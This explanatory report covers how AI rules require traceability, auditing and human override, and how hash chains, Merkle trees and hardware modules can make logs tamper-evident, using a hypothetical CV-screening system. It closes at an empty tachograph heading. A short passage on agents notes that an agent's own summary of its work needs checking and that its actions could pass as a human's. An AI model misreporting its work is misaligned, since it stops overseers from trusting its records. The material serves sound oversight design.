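# Traceability, auditing and human override in AI rules, and the use of hardware controls as evidence of compliance

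## The frameworks and the three things they ask for

Lawmakers and standards bodies want AI systems to be traceable, auditable and open to human override, especially where a system affects someone's job, credit, health or liberty. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what a system did, on what input and in which version. Auditability means that someone inside or outside the organization can check the system against stated criteria. Human override is a person's power to disregard, replace or reverse the system's output, or to stop the system. The European Union has written all three into binding law, while the best-known federal framework in the United States is voluntary. In both places, most evidence of a company's compliance consists of documents and software records that the company itself keeps, and outsiders have to trust them. Some engineers therefore look to hardware, because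 a chip can sign a statement of which software it ran, protect a log, or enforce a limit that ordinary software cannot lift.

### One system, 50,000 applications a day

A hypothetical example illustrates the terms. A software company sells a system that reads CVs, and employers connect it to their recruitment pages. It gives every application a score from 0 to 100, and a recruiter opens the applications that score above a cut-off. The system handles 50,000 applications a day across all its customers.

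Under the EU's AI Act, the software company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Each employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. Both definitions are in Article 3. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current wording. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, so the Act's strictest duties short of a ban apply to it.

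Suppose an applicant complains in March about a rejection in January. If the system is traceable, the vendor can find the CV as the system received it, the model version that scored it, the score, the cut-off, and whether a recruiter looked at it. If the vendor has since updated the model four times and kept only the word "rejected", nobody can explain or repeat the decision. Article 12 of the Act therefore requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" in an event log throughout their lifetime.

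The Act has no article specifically on auditability. The nearest is Article 11, which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information they need to assess it. The conformity assessment, a check before sale, draws on the same material. An auditor also needs criteria. Before anyone can audit whether a CV screener is fair, someone must specify which groups to compare, which measure to use, and how large a gap is too large.

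To allow human override, Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to decide against using it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. A safe state is one in which the stopped system causes no further harm. For the CV screener, this would presumably be a queue in which applications wait, unrejected, for a person to read them.

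Each of these depends on the other two. An auditor without records can test today's version with made-up CVs, but can't find out how January's version treated real applicants. A recruiter can overrule only the decisions she can see. If the cut-off removes 80 percent of applications, the system rejects 40,000 people a day who never appear on her screen, and she can't use her power to reverse those rejections. Only a log of reversals can show whether recruiters ever use that power, and an auditor who finds no reversals in a month has reason to ask why.

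The Act makes this link explicit in one case, remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The log must identify the people who confirmed the match.

### Which instruments bind, and whom

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU country. It covers providers anywhere that sell into the Union, deployers in the Union, and firms abroad if people in the Union use their system's output. For example, it covers a vendor in Texas that ranks candidates for a job in Dublin. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates.

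The American counterpart is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes measurement and technology standards. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the policies and responsibilities that apply to the other three, such as who at the CV vendor is responsible for a bad model update. Map means working out where the system operates and whom it could harm. Measure means testing for those harms, for instance by comparing error rates between groups of applicants. Manage means deciding which problems to fix first and fixing them.

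NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into categories and subcategories, but warns that the actions under them are not a checklist. This makes the framework adaptable, but it also means that a vendor's claim to "follow the NIST framework" gives an outsider little to test.

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework, for public comment until 8 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the current US administration wants to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Judging by *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), an article on the industrial-security news site ISSSource, the changes are modest. The draft stays voluntary and keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories, so organisations using version 1.0 need to change little. It covers generative AI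 and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in more detail, and it clarifies who in an organisation does what. The White House had already told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, is a standard for management systems. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work (policies, risk assessments, internal audits, corrections) and sets no threshold that an individual product must meet. Adoption is voluntary, but a company can pay a certification body to certify that it conforms, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of a contract. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on a German data-protection site, discusses it alongside a newer European standard, EN 18286, as evidence for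 the AI Act. Only EN 18286 carries a legal presumption of compliance.

Companies also make promises to governments. Under the AI Pact, a European Commission initiative, firms volunteer to meet key obligations of the AI Act ahead of time. In the United States, the most prominent set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom does it cover? | Since when? |
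|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors, including some firms outside the EU | In force since 1 August 2024; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Any organisation that adopts it | January 2023; draft of version 2.0 on 9 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless a contract requires it | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | December 2023 |
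| AI Pact | No | Companies that sign | First pledges in September 2024 |
| White House Accord | No | Companies that sign | September 2026 |

### How a general duty becomes something testable

Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. No engineer can test a product against that phrase. An engineer can't tell from it whether the CV screener should log every score or only the rejections, or whether it has to keep the CV itself.

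EU product law has a routine for this problem, which it also uses for toys and lifts. The legislature writes essential requirements into law and leaves the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* explains. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard, which their committees draft. The Commission reviews the draft and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. The law then presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standard complies with the corresponding requirement, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. This is called the presumption of conformity.

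The standard is optional. A provider may show compliance some other way, but it must then make its own case that its logging is "appropriate". If the provider follows the standard, the authority must show that something is wrong despite that.

The routine has run very late for AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final formal vote.

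Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has gained legal effect so far. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It supports Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. The other standards were still in development in October, so the CV vendor can now earn a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not for its logs or its override.

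The haste makes the process less open. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a European Ombudsman notice of 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on how the standards bodies do this work. Her request matters more here than it would for a purely technical standard, because these committees will in effect decide how much of a record a rejected applicant can count on.

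General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice instead. Following the code can help a developer show compliance, but according to the European Parliament briefing, only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

### The 2026 delay

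The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, they now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The postponement covers the duties on logs, documentation and human oversight, along with most other duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems.

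Much of the Act took effect on its original schedule. The original bans, such as the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions took effect on 2 August 2026. The amendment also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and these bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

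The legislature gave its reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the regulation. The standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise the system. Keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance and put the effective start of the rules at risk.

Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponement does not change those demands. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. Digital-rights groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the package because they saw it as a retreat from protections the EU had already promised. In the sixteen months between the old date and the new one, the CV screener would process about 24 million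 applications. Data-protection and discrimination law still cover those applicants, but the AI Act's duties on logs and override do not.

The legislature has a fair case for the later dates, since duties that nobody can test and few authorities can enforce protect people less than they seem to. The grace period is harder to defend. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the whole type and model, so once a vendor has lawfully sold one unit, it can go on selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption existed before the amendment, but with the later date it covers far more systems. Under the old timetable, a CV screener that first went on sale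 in September 2026 would have needed logs and an override from its first day. Now, if it is sold only to private employers and its design stays the same, it may never need them. Vendors of AI software rarely leave a design unchanged for long, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Whichever framework applies, a record is of little use to an outsider who cannot tell whether someone has changed it. Hashes and digital signatures are two standard tools for checking this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed with a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the CV vendor sends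 an auditor the hash of January's log at the end of January, the auditor can recompute it in June and will notice if anyone has changed a score of 41 to 14. This works only if the hash is stored where the vendor cannot rewrite it, because otherwise the vendor could alter the log and replace the hash to match. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the data. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that file and that only a holder of the secret key could have made it. Neither tool shows whether the data were true to begin with, so if the system logged the wrong score in January, the log will still pass both checks.

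## What a system must record while it runs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording, so a recruiter's handwritten notes cannot replace an event log. A CV screener must be able to log any events relevant to three purposes given in the article, which does not list specific events for a CV screener to record.

One purpose of logging is to help people notice when the system may present a risk or when a change may be a substantial modification. "Presenting a risk" is a term from EU product-safety law, which for AI systems means a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable for the intended use. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Suppose the CV vendor retrains its model in May and the new version gives older applicants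 lower scores. With a log of scores and model versions, the vendor can see that the drop began with the May version. Systems covered by the grace period for older products have no such logging duty, so there may be no record to prove a significant design change, which would end the exemption.

The log must also support post-market monitoring, the provider's routine for collecting and reviewing experience with a system after sale. *Record-Keeping*, appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to Article 12, gives drift detection as an example. Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or accuracy after training. If applicants begin to write their CVs with chatbots, average scores might rise from 52 to 68 in a year even though the applicants are no better qualified. A fixed cut-off would then let through far more people than the employer intended. The vendor can detect this change only if it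 has kept the previous year's scores.

Finally, the log has to let the deployer monitor the system in operation. Under Article 26, an employer that has reason to think the screener presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents. Under the Act, these include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination by a CV screener could count as one. An employer must be able to read the log to find such discrimination in it, so Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

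### The stricter list for biometric identification

Remote biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 sets a minimum list. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the log must include:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the results

The list covers matches only. If a system compares 100,000 faces from recorded footage with a watchlist and reports 12 matches, the log has to contain those 12 faces. This spares the other 99,988 people from having their images stored, but it also means nobody can use the log to find out how many wanted people the system missed.

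### Who keeps the records, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions keep theirs with the records that financial law already requires.

Whichever company hosts the CV screener, the vendor or the employer, controls its scoring log. In practice the records may be split, with the score and model version in the vendor's log and the cut-off and the recruiter's actions in the employer's recruitment software. To reconstruct the January rejection, someone must join the two sets of records, which is possible only if both companies used the same application number, which the Act does not require, and neither has deleted its records.

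Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. The same applies to the quality-management documents and the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system complies. EU countries must also set rules on access to these documents if a provider goes bankrupt.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk system must contain. The provider must describe the system's general logic, what its designers optimised it for, where the training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned the data, and any pre-trained models from other companies. The provider must also describe the oversight measures and the relevant changes over the system's life, and include dated and signed test logs and reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

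Because these periods differ, an authority in 2035 could still read how the vendor designed and tested its 2028 CV screener, but the vendor could lawfully have deleted every record of what the system did to applicants. Article 18 and Annex IV also do not list the model file among the things to keep. A vendor that kept the January log but deleted the January model can look up the score of 41, but cannot run the CV again to see whether a different date of birth would have changed the score.

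### Two draft standards that fill in the law

Two draft standards go into the detail that Article 12 leaves out. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), an article in a newsletter on AI regulation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the AI Act.

Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final in June 2026, when Smith wrote. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but offers only the 2025 draft for order. A twelve-week public consultation and ballot on prEN 18229-1 opened on 28 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2026), whose catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. Following either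 draft does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

If CEN and CENELEC publish the European text without a final vote, as the exceptional measures of October 2025 allow, they will address the consultation comments in the next version of the standard. The first legally useful edition could then contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, or an expected change that fails to happen. An application that reaches the CV screener but never gets a score is therefore an event, even though a log of completed scores would not include it.

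The provider then decides how much traceability is needed for each hazardous situation it has identified, meaning circumstances that expose people to a possible source of harm. Some situations trigger extra requirements. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take far longer than six months. It is unclear whether a lost job counts as irreversible, since the applicant can apply elsewhere but won't get that job back. Unfair screening also often shows up only when someone compares thousands of outcomes, so a cautious vendor would plan to keep logs for longer than the legal minimum.

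The draft also covers continually reassessing which events to log, and storing, retaining and protecting the logs (the next section deals with alteration). For biometric systems, it defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. This helps when a camera runs all day, because "each use" in Article 12 could otherwise mean a day or a single face.

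The draft defines traceability more narrowly than people usually do. For the purposes of Article 12, the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The definition mentions neither applicants nor employers. A log might show that the approved version ran normally throughout January without showing why one person got 41 points. Providers may log individual decisions anyway because deployers need to monitor the system, but a compliant log will not necessarily explain why an applicant was rejected.

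ISO/IEC 24970 leaves similar choices to the provider. Under the draft circulated in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the provider decides, mainly on the basis of risk, which events to detect, which of them are relevant, and which of those to log. The provider must explain its criteria in the technical documentation, along with any limits it accepted for reasons of privacy or storage. It must also specify what happens when logging fails, for instance when the log's memory is full. For the CV screener, the provider has to choose between letting it continue to score applicants, which produces decisions that nobody can trace, and stopping it, which lets applications pile up.

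VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, sorts the events that trigger logging into three groups. Normal operation includes user requests and software errors. Automated monitoring covers events such as model drift, signs of unwanted bias, or inputs unlike those the system was built for. Human oversight covers interventions by people, so the system should log when a recruiter reverses a rejection.

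Relying on the provider's own risk analysis weakens both drafts. A vendor that never considers age discrimination a hazard has little reason to log anything that would reveal it. Reassessment can correct the logging for future applicants, but it cannot restore records that the system never made. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

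The drafts are also less uniform than early advocates wanted. BSI's *AI system logging*, a proposal on the British standards body's website, called for a defined log format with machine-readable schemas, so that software could check any vendor's logs. It also raised the possibility of sending log data to regulators in real time. Commission observers replied that this might not be necessary and that a "blackbox" approach, in which someone retrieves the data when needed, might be enough. ISO/IEC 24970 contains an information model, a sample structure for the data, but only in a non-binding annex. An auditor who examines ten CV screeners may therefore have to learn a different log format for each.

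### One log entry for one application

ISO/IEC 24970 lists the usual parts of a log entry: a timestamp, an identifier for the source, a code for the type of event, the data themselves and a severity level. The table shows these parts for one application. The values are invented, and a real vendor could reasonably choose other fields.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14 January 2028, 09:32:07, UTC+1 | Places the decision in time and order |
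| Source | Scoring service, server 3 | Locates faults in one component |
| Event code | Score produced | Separates scores from errors and overrides |
| Application number | A random code, with the name in a separate table | Links the entry to the employer's records |
| Job and employer | Two codes | Allows comparison within one vacancy |
| Model version | 4.2.1, with the hash of the model file | Shows which model produced the score |
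| Input | Hash of the CV file, plus the features the model used | Shows what the model worked from |
| Score and cut-off | 41 and 60 | Shows the result and the rule |
| Outcome | Not shown to a recruiter | Separates automatic rejections from human ones |
| Severity | Normal | Helps staff to find problems |

If a recruiter later opens the application and reverses the rejection, the system writes a second entry with the same application number, the time and the recruiter's user code.

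The hash of the CV can confirm that a CV the applicant produces in March is the same file that the system scored in January. Nobody can recover the CV from the hash, so a full reconstruction still requires somebody to have kept the file. For the model itself, the appliedAI guide recommends giving each training run and dataset a unique identifier, so that the vendor can trace version 4.2.1 back to the data it was trained on.

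An entry like this might take up 4 kB. At 50,000 applications a day, the log would grow by 200 MB a day. Over 183 days, roughly the legal minimum, it would reach about 37 GB and 9.15 million entries, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. If the vendor also stored every CV as a 200 kB file, that would add about 1.8 TB, still a trivial cost for a company of this size. Storage is therefore a poor reason for this vendor to keep a limited log, though it would be a better reason for a system that processes continuous video.

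### What the voluntary frameworks ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, whose European edition is CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2026), treats logging as a management matter. One control in its annex requires the organisation to decide in which phases of a system's life to record event logs, and to record them at least while the system is in use. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The logging control sets no minimum period for keeping logs, so a certificate is evidence that the vendor has a policy on logs, but not that it keeps them for any particular length of time.

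NIST's framework is looser. Its Measure function includes monitoring a system's behaviour in production and documenting test sets and metrics, and its Manage function includes documented processes for tracking and recovering from incidents and errors. None of these outcomes requires an automatic event log. A vendor could satisfy much of this with good test reports and a list of incidents, and still be unable to say how its system treated a particular applicant.

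### Agents

Article 12 fits a system that takes one input and produces one output, whereas an AI agent carries out a task in several steps and chooses tools such as web search or email as it goes. The article's wording has hardly changed since November 2022, when a draft of the Act, quoted in the BSI proposal, had the same three purposes and the same four items for biometric systems.

Suppose the vendor replaces its CV screener with an agent that reads the CV, looks up the applicant's former employers on the web, uses another company's model to check whether a foreign degree is equivalent to a local one, scores the application and sends a rejection email. If the web search finds a different person with the same name, each later step may still be correct given what came before, and the final score will look well supported. Only a log entry for the search will reveal the mistake.

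Such a log needs several things that the single-score entry lacks. Every step in a task needs the same task number and a reference to the step that triggered it. Web companies already use this method, which they call distributed tracing. The entry for a tool call should contain what the tool returned as well as what the agent requested, because the web page may have changed by March. The log must also distinguish the agent from the person whose account it uses, or a rejection that the agent sent from a recruiter's mailbox will look like the recruiter's own decision. The surrounding software should write the entries, because an agent's summary of its own work would also need to be checked.

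The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 covers some of this, listing decision handoffs between AI systems and the coordination of several models as sources of log data. It also requires logging functions to link related events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A vendor whose agent relies on an outside model might argue that it can't trace what happens inside that model, or even identify which version answered.

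Article 25(4) of the Act gives the vendor some leverage, because it requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The vendor could use this requirement to demand a version number with every answer. A small company may struggle to get such terms from a large AI developer, and the voluntary contract terms that the Commission's AI Office may draft would help only if developers accept them.

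The agent would also produce more data. With 30 entries of 4 kB per application, it would record 6 GB a day and about 1.1 TB over 183 days. Engineers often keep only a sample of this much tracing data, which is fine for finding slow servers, but a one-in-a-hundred sample would leave 99 percent of applicants without a complete record of how the agent handled their applications.

### Logs and data protection

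Almost every field that makes a log useful to an applicant also makes it personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, in Articles 19 and 26(6), applies "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law.

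The conflict is milder in the first six months than it may seem. The GDPR lets a company process data to meet a legal obligation, and people generally cannot demand that the company delete data it must keep for that reason. The CV vendor can rely on this only once the logging duty starts in December 2027. But a duty to keep logs does not justify every field in them. The vendor would find it hard to defend logging whole CVs, with photographs and home addresses, when a few extracted features would serve the log's purpose.

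After six months the vendor needs a better reason to keep the data. The draft European standard may supply one where harm is irreversible, but a standard cannot override the GDPR. Keeping data "until someone can identify the harm" fits poorly with that law, under which companies are expected to say when they will delete data. An applicant could fairly object if a vendor kept her employment history for five years in case the vendor turned out to have discriminated against her, but she could also fairly object if the evidence was gone before anyone noticed the pattern.

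The drafts offer several partial answers. Logging software can filter or redact data before storing it. Access rules can determine who may read or delete entries. According to VDE, the international draft allows outsiders access only if they can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. ISO/IEC 24970 also provides for de-identification, altering the data so that nobody can identify the person directly or indirectly.

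De-identifying the log protects applicants well but removes much of the information an individual applicant may need. If the vendor cuts every link between entries and people, it can still compare score distributions between model versions, but it can't find the entry of an applicant who later complains. As a compromise, the vendor can replace names with random codes and keep the table that matches codes to names locked in a separate place. The entries are still personal data for anyone with access to the table, and a rare career history may identify an applicant even without it.

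The vendor could reasonably keep different fields for different periods. It might delete the extracted CV features after six months, keep the coded scores, cut-offs and model versions until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed, and then keep only monthly statistics. It could then no longer reconstruct old decisions in full, but it could still answer most questions about how the system behaved. It would also need a way to show that it deleted the missing fields on schedule, because routine deletion can look like the removal of evidence to an outsider.

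## How records can be made hard to alter

The CV vendor keeps the log that might show whether it treated an applicant unlawfully. If she complains, the vendor has a motive to change the log, and its administrator password lets it do so. The text of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu does not require that later changes to logs be detectable.

Other parts of the law add only a little protection. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use or output, but a vendor is not a third party to its own product. An authority could argue that a log the vendor can silently edit fails to give an appropriate level of traceability, but that argument might not succeed. The draft European logging standard has a clause on log protection, but it must be short, because the contents list from CEN-CENELEC shows all the requirements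 on storage, retention, protection and privacy on a single page.

Engineers usually aim for a tamper-evident log, in which alteration is possible but detectable. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) considered it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying or changing the records it holds, so they looked for ways to make the keeper prove repeatedly that it had not done so.

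### Hash chains

A hash chain links each record to the one before it. The system computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record. The first record uses an agreed starting value. If somebody changes the score in record 3 from 41 to 14, then h(3) changes, which changes h(4), and so on to the end. The last hash, called the head, is only 32 bytes long but depends on every record and on their order.

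Several recent designs for AI logs use such a chain. *Mandato* (2026), a scheme for AI agents that act under digitally signed instructions, adds a record of every decision to a chain. It replaces sensitive values with hashes, so the operator can reveal a value later without keeping personal data in bulk.

A chain that only the vendor holds has the same weakness as a single hash, because the vendor can change a record and recompute everything after it. For six months of records, this would take a laptop minutes. The vendor could also cut records off the end. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes software for assistants that watch a user's screen, reports that its checking function detects changed or reordered entries but accepts a log that someone has cut short or emptied. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, stores the chain's length and head in a separate file,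 which exposes simple truncation. However, that file is on the same machine, so a person who can edit the log can probably edit the file too.

### Depositing the head with an outsider

As with a single hash, the remedy is to store the head where the vendor can't alter it. Sending it to an auditor every evening takes 32 bytes a day, or less than 6 kB over 183 days. Once the auditor holds the head for 14 January, the vendor can't change a record from that day or earlier without producing a different head. The vendor can still change a day's records before sending that evening's head, but sending it every minute leaves much less time to do so.

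The outsider could also be a timestamping service. The vendor sends the head, and the service adds the time and signs both, without seeing the log. *Mandato* uses ordinary timestamps in its basic version. Its target is to use timestamps from a qualified trust service provider, a company that an EU country supervises for this purpose. A timestamp proves that the head existed by a certain time, but not that the events in the log happened at the times recorded there.

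An auditor must also compare the heads she holds with the log. Six months of daily heads in an unread mailbox offer no protection until someone does this. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the keeper knows nobody will check a particular head, it can tamper with the records behind that head without risk.

### Merkle trees and the size of a proof

Checking a single record in a chain is cumbersome. To connect one January application to the head from June, the auditor needs data from every later entry. For an average application, that is half the log, or about 4.6 million entries. The data comes to 146 MB even if the chain is built from 32-byte hashes of the records instead of the records themselves.

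A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof far smaller. Take eight records. The vendor hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. To show that record 4 is in the log, it sends the auditor the record and three hashes:

1. the hash of record 3
2. the combined hash of records 1 and 2
3. the combined hash of records 5 to 8

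The auditor hashes record 4 herself and combines the result with each of these hashes in turn. If she arrives at the root she already holds, record 4 was in the log when the vendor deposited that root. The vendor can't fake a match, because it would need to find different data with the same hash.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n records needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. The CV vendor's 9.15 million records fall between 2²³ (8,388,608) and 2²⁴ (16,777,216), so the proof needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof discloses no other applicant's record. The vendor should still add a random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record and test the guess against its hash.

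In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, a proof for one event among 80 million was 3 KB, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009. At that speed, it would handle the vendor's 50,000 daily applications in less than half a minute.

The vendor can use the same tree to prove that it has only added to its log. For example, given the roots from January and June, it can prove that the June log begins with exactly the January records, in the same order. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) sets out both kinds of proof for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. By its formula, the January-to-June proof would take at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

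A dishonest vendor could also keep two logs, showing one root to the auditor and another to an employer. Each log would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can do this, and conclude that users of their protocol have to treat each log as a trusted third party. To address this, the recipients can compare roots, or the vendor can publish a single root where everyone sees the same one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for this, a ledger that many parties hold copies of, though a regulator's web page would probably work as well.

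Trees also help a vendor show that routine deletion was legitimate. Crosby and Wallach attach attributes to the branches of the tree, and these could include the date until which the vendor must keep a record. The vendor can then delete old records, leave their hashes in place, and prove that it deleted nothing it should have kept.

### What hardware adds

If the vendor keeps its signing key in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the file can sign a false log on another machine. A hardware security module is a device that creates the key internally and signs data for software without ever releasing the key. Someone who breaks into the vendor's server can therefore misuse the key only while they have access to the module.

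This alone doesn't stop the vendor, which owns the module, from using it in June to sign a rewritten January log. A counter that nobody can turn back makes that harder. The module adds one to the counter with every signature and includes the number in what it signs. If the January records carry numbers up to 1,550,000 and the module has since reached 9,150,000, a rewritten January record will get a number above 9,150,000 and stand out. Deleting records from the middle leaves a gap in the numbers. If the vendor cuts 500 records off the end, an auditor who can query the module directly will find its counter 500 ahead of the log.

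The module can also provide trusted time. It has its own clock and includes the time in the data it signs, so the timestamp doesn't depend on the server's clock. But if the vendor can set the module's clock freely, the signed time is only as trustworthy as the vendor. A timestamp from an outside service avoids this problem but needs a network connection.

Hardware is most useful where outsiders can't receive heads often, for example in a lorry that spends days out of contact. Its weakness is that the suspect may own the device and have the tools and time to tamper with it. Crosby and Wallach preferred regular outside checks because these don't depend on a device resisting its owner's tampering. A CV vendor with a permanent internet connection could get most of the benefit by depositing heads with outsiders daily, without buying hardware.

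### Records that are missing or false

None of these tools can show that the system recorded every event, and like a plain hash or signature, they can't show that a record was true. The vendor could score some applicants on a second server that has no log. It could also log a harmless reason for a rejection that depended on age. In both cases the chain would be intact and the signatures valid. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator, but this can only mean that no logged decision is missing, because a decision that bypassed the logging software never entered the chain.

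An auditor can find missing records only by comparing the log with something outside it. For example, the employers' recruitment software counts the applications it sends. If it sent 50,000 on a given day and the log has 49,200 entries, the vendor must account for the other 800. The vendor could also give each applicant a signed receipt when the CV arrives. An applicant could later demand proof that her application is in the log, and if the vendor couldn't supply it, her receipt would be evidence that the vendor had received the application.

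Certificate Transparency goes further by making unlogged certificates useless. A log returns a signed timestamp for every certificate it accepts, and web browsers can refuse a certificate without one. Laurie and colleagues expect this to give issuers a strong reason to log every certificate. An employer could likewise configure its recruitment software to ignore any score that arrives without a signed log receipt. The second server would then be no use to the vendor unless the employer colluded.

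A record can also be lost if the system returns a score before writing the record and crashes in between. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines this problem for AI audit evidence, using a design that shows for each request whether the record is safely stored, and measures the overhead. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* puts availability first, so if it can't update the file that holds the chain's head, it notes the failure and keeps running. That may suit a memory tool, but a vendor that wanted a period in its log that was easier to alter would only have to make the update fail.

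False content is harder to deal with because the only remedy is a second source for the same fact. If the vendor of a CV screener has kept both the CV and the model, an auditor could run the CV through the model again and compare the new score with the recorded one.

### Tachographs in lorries

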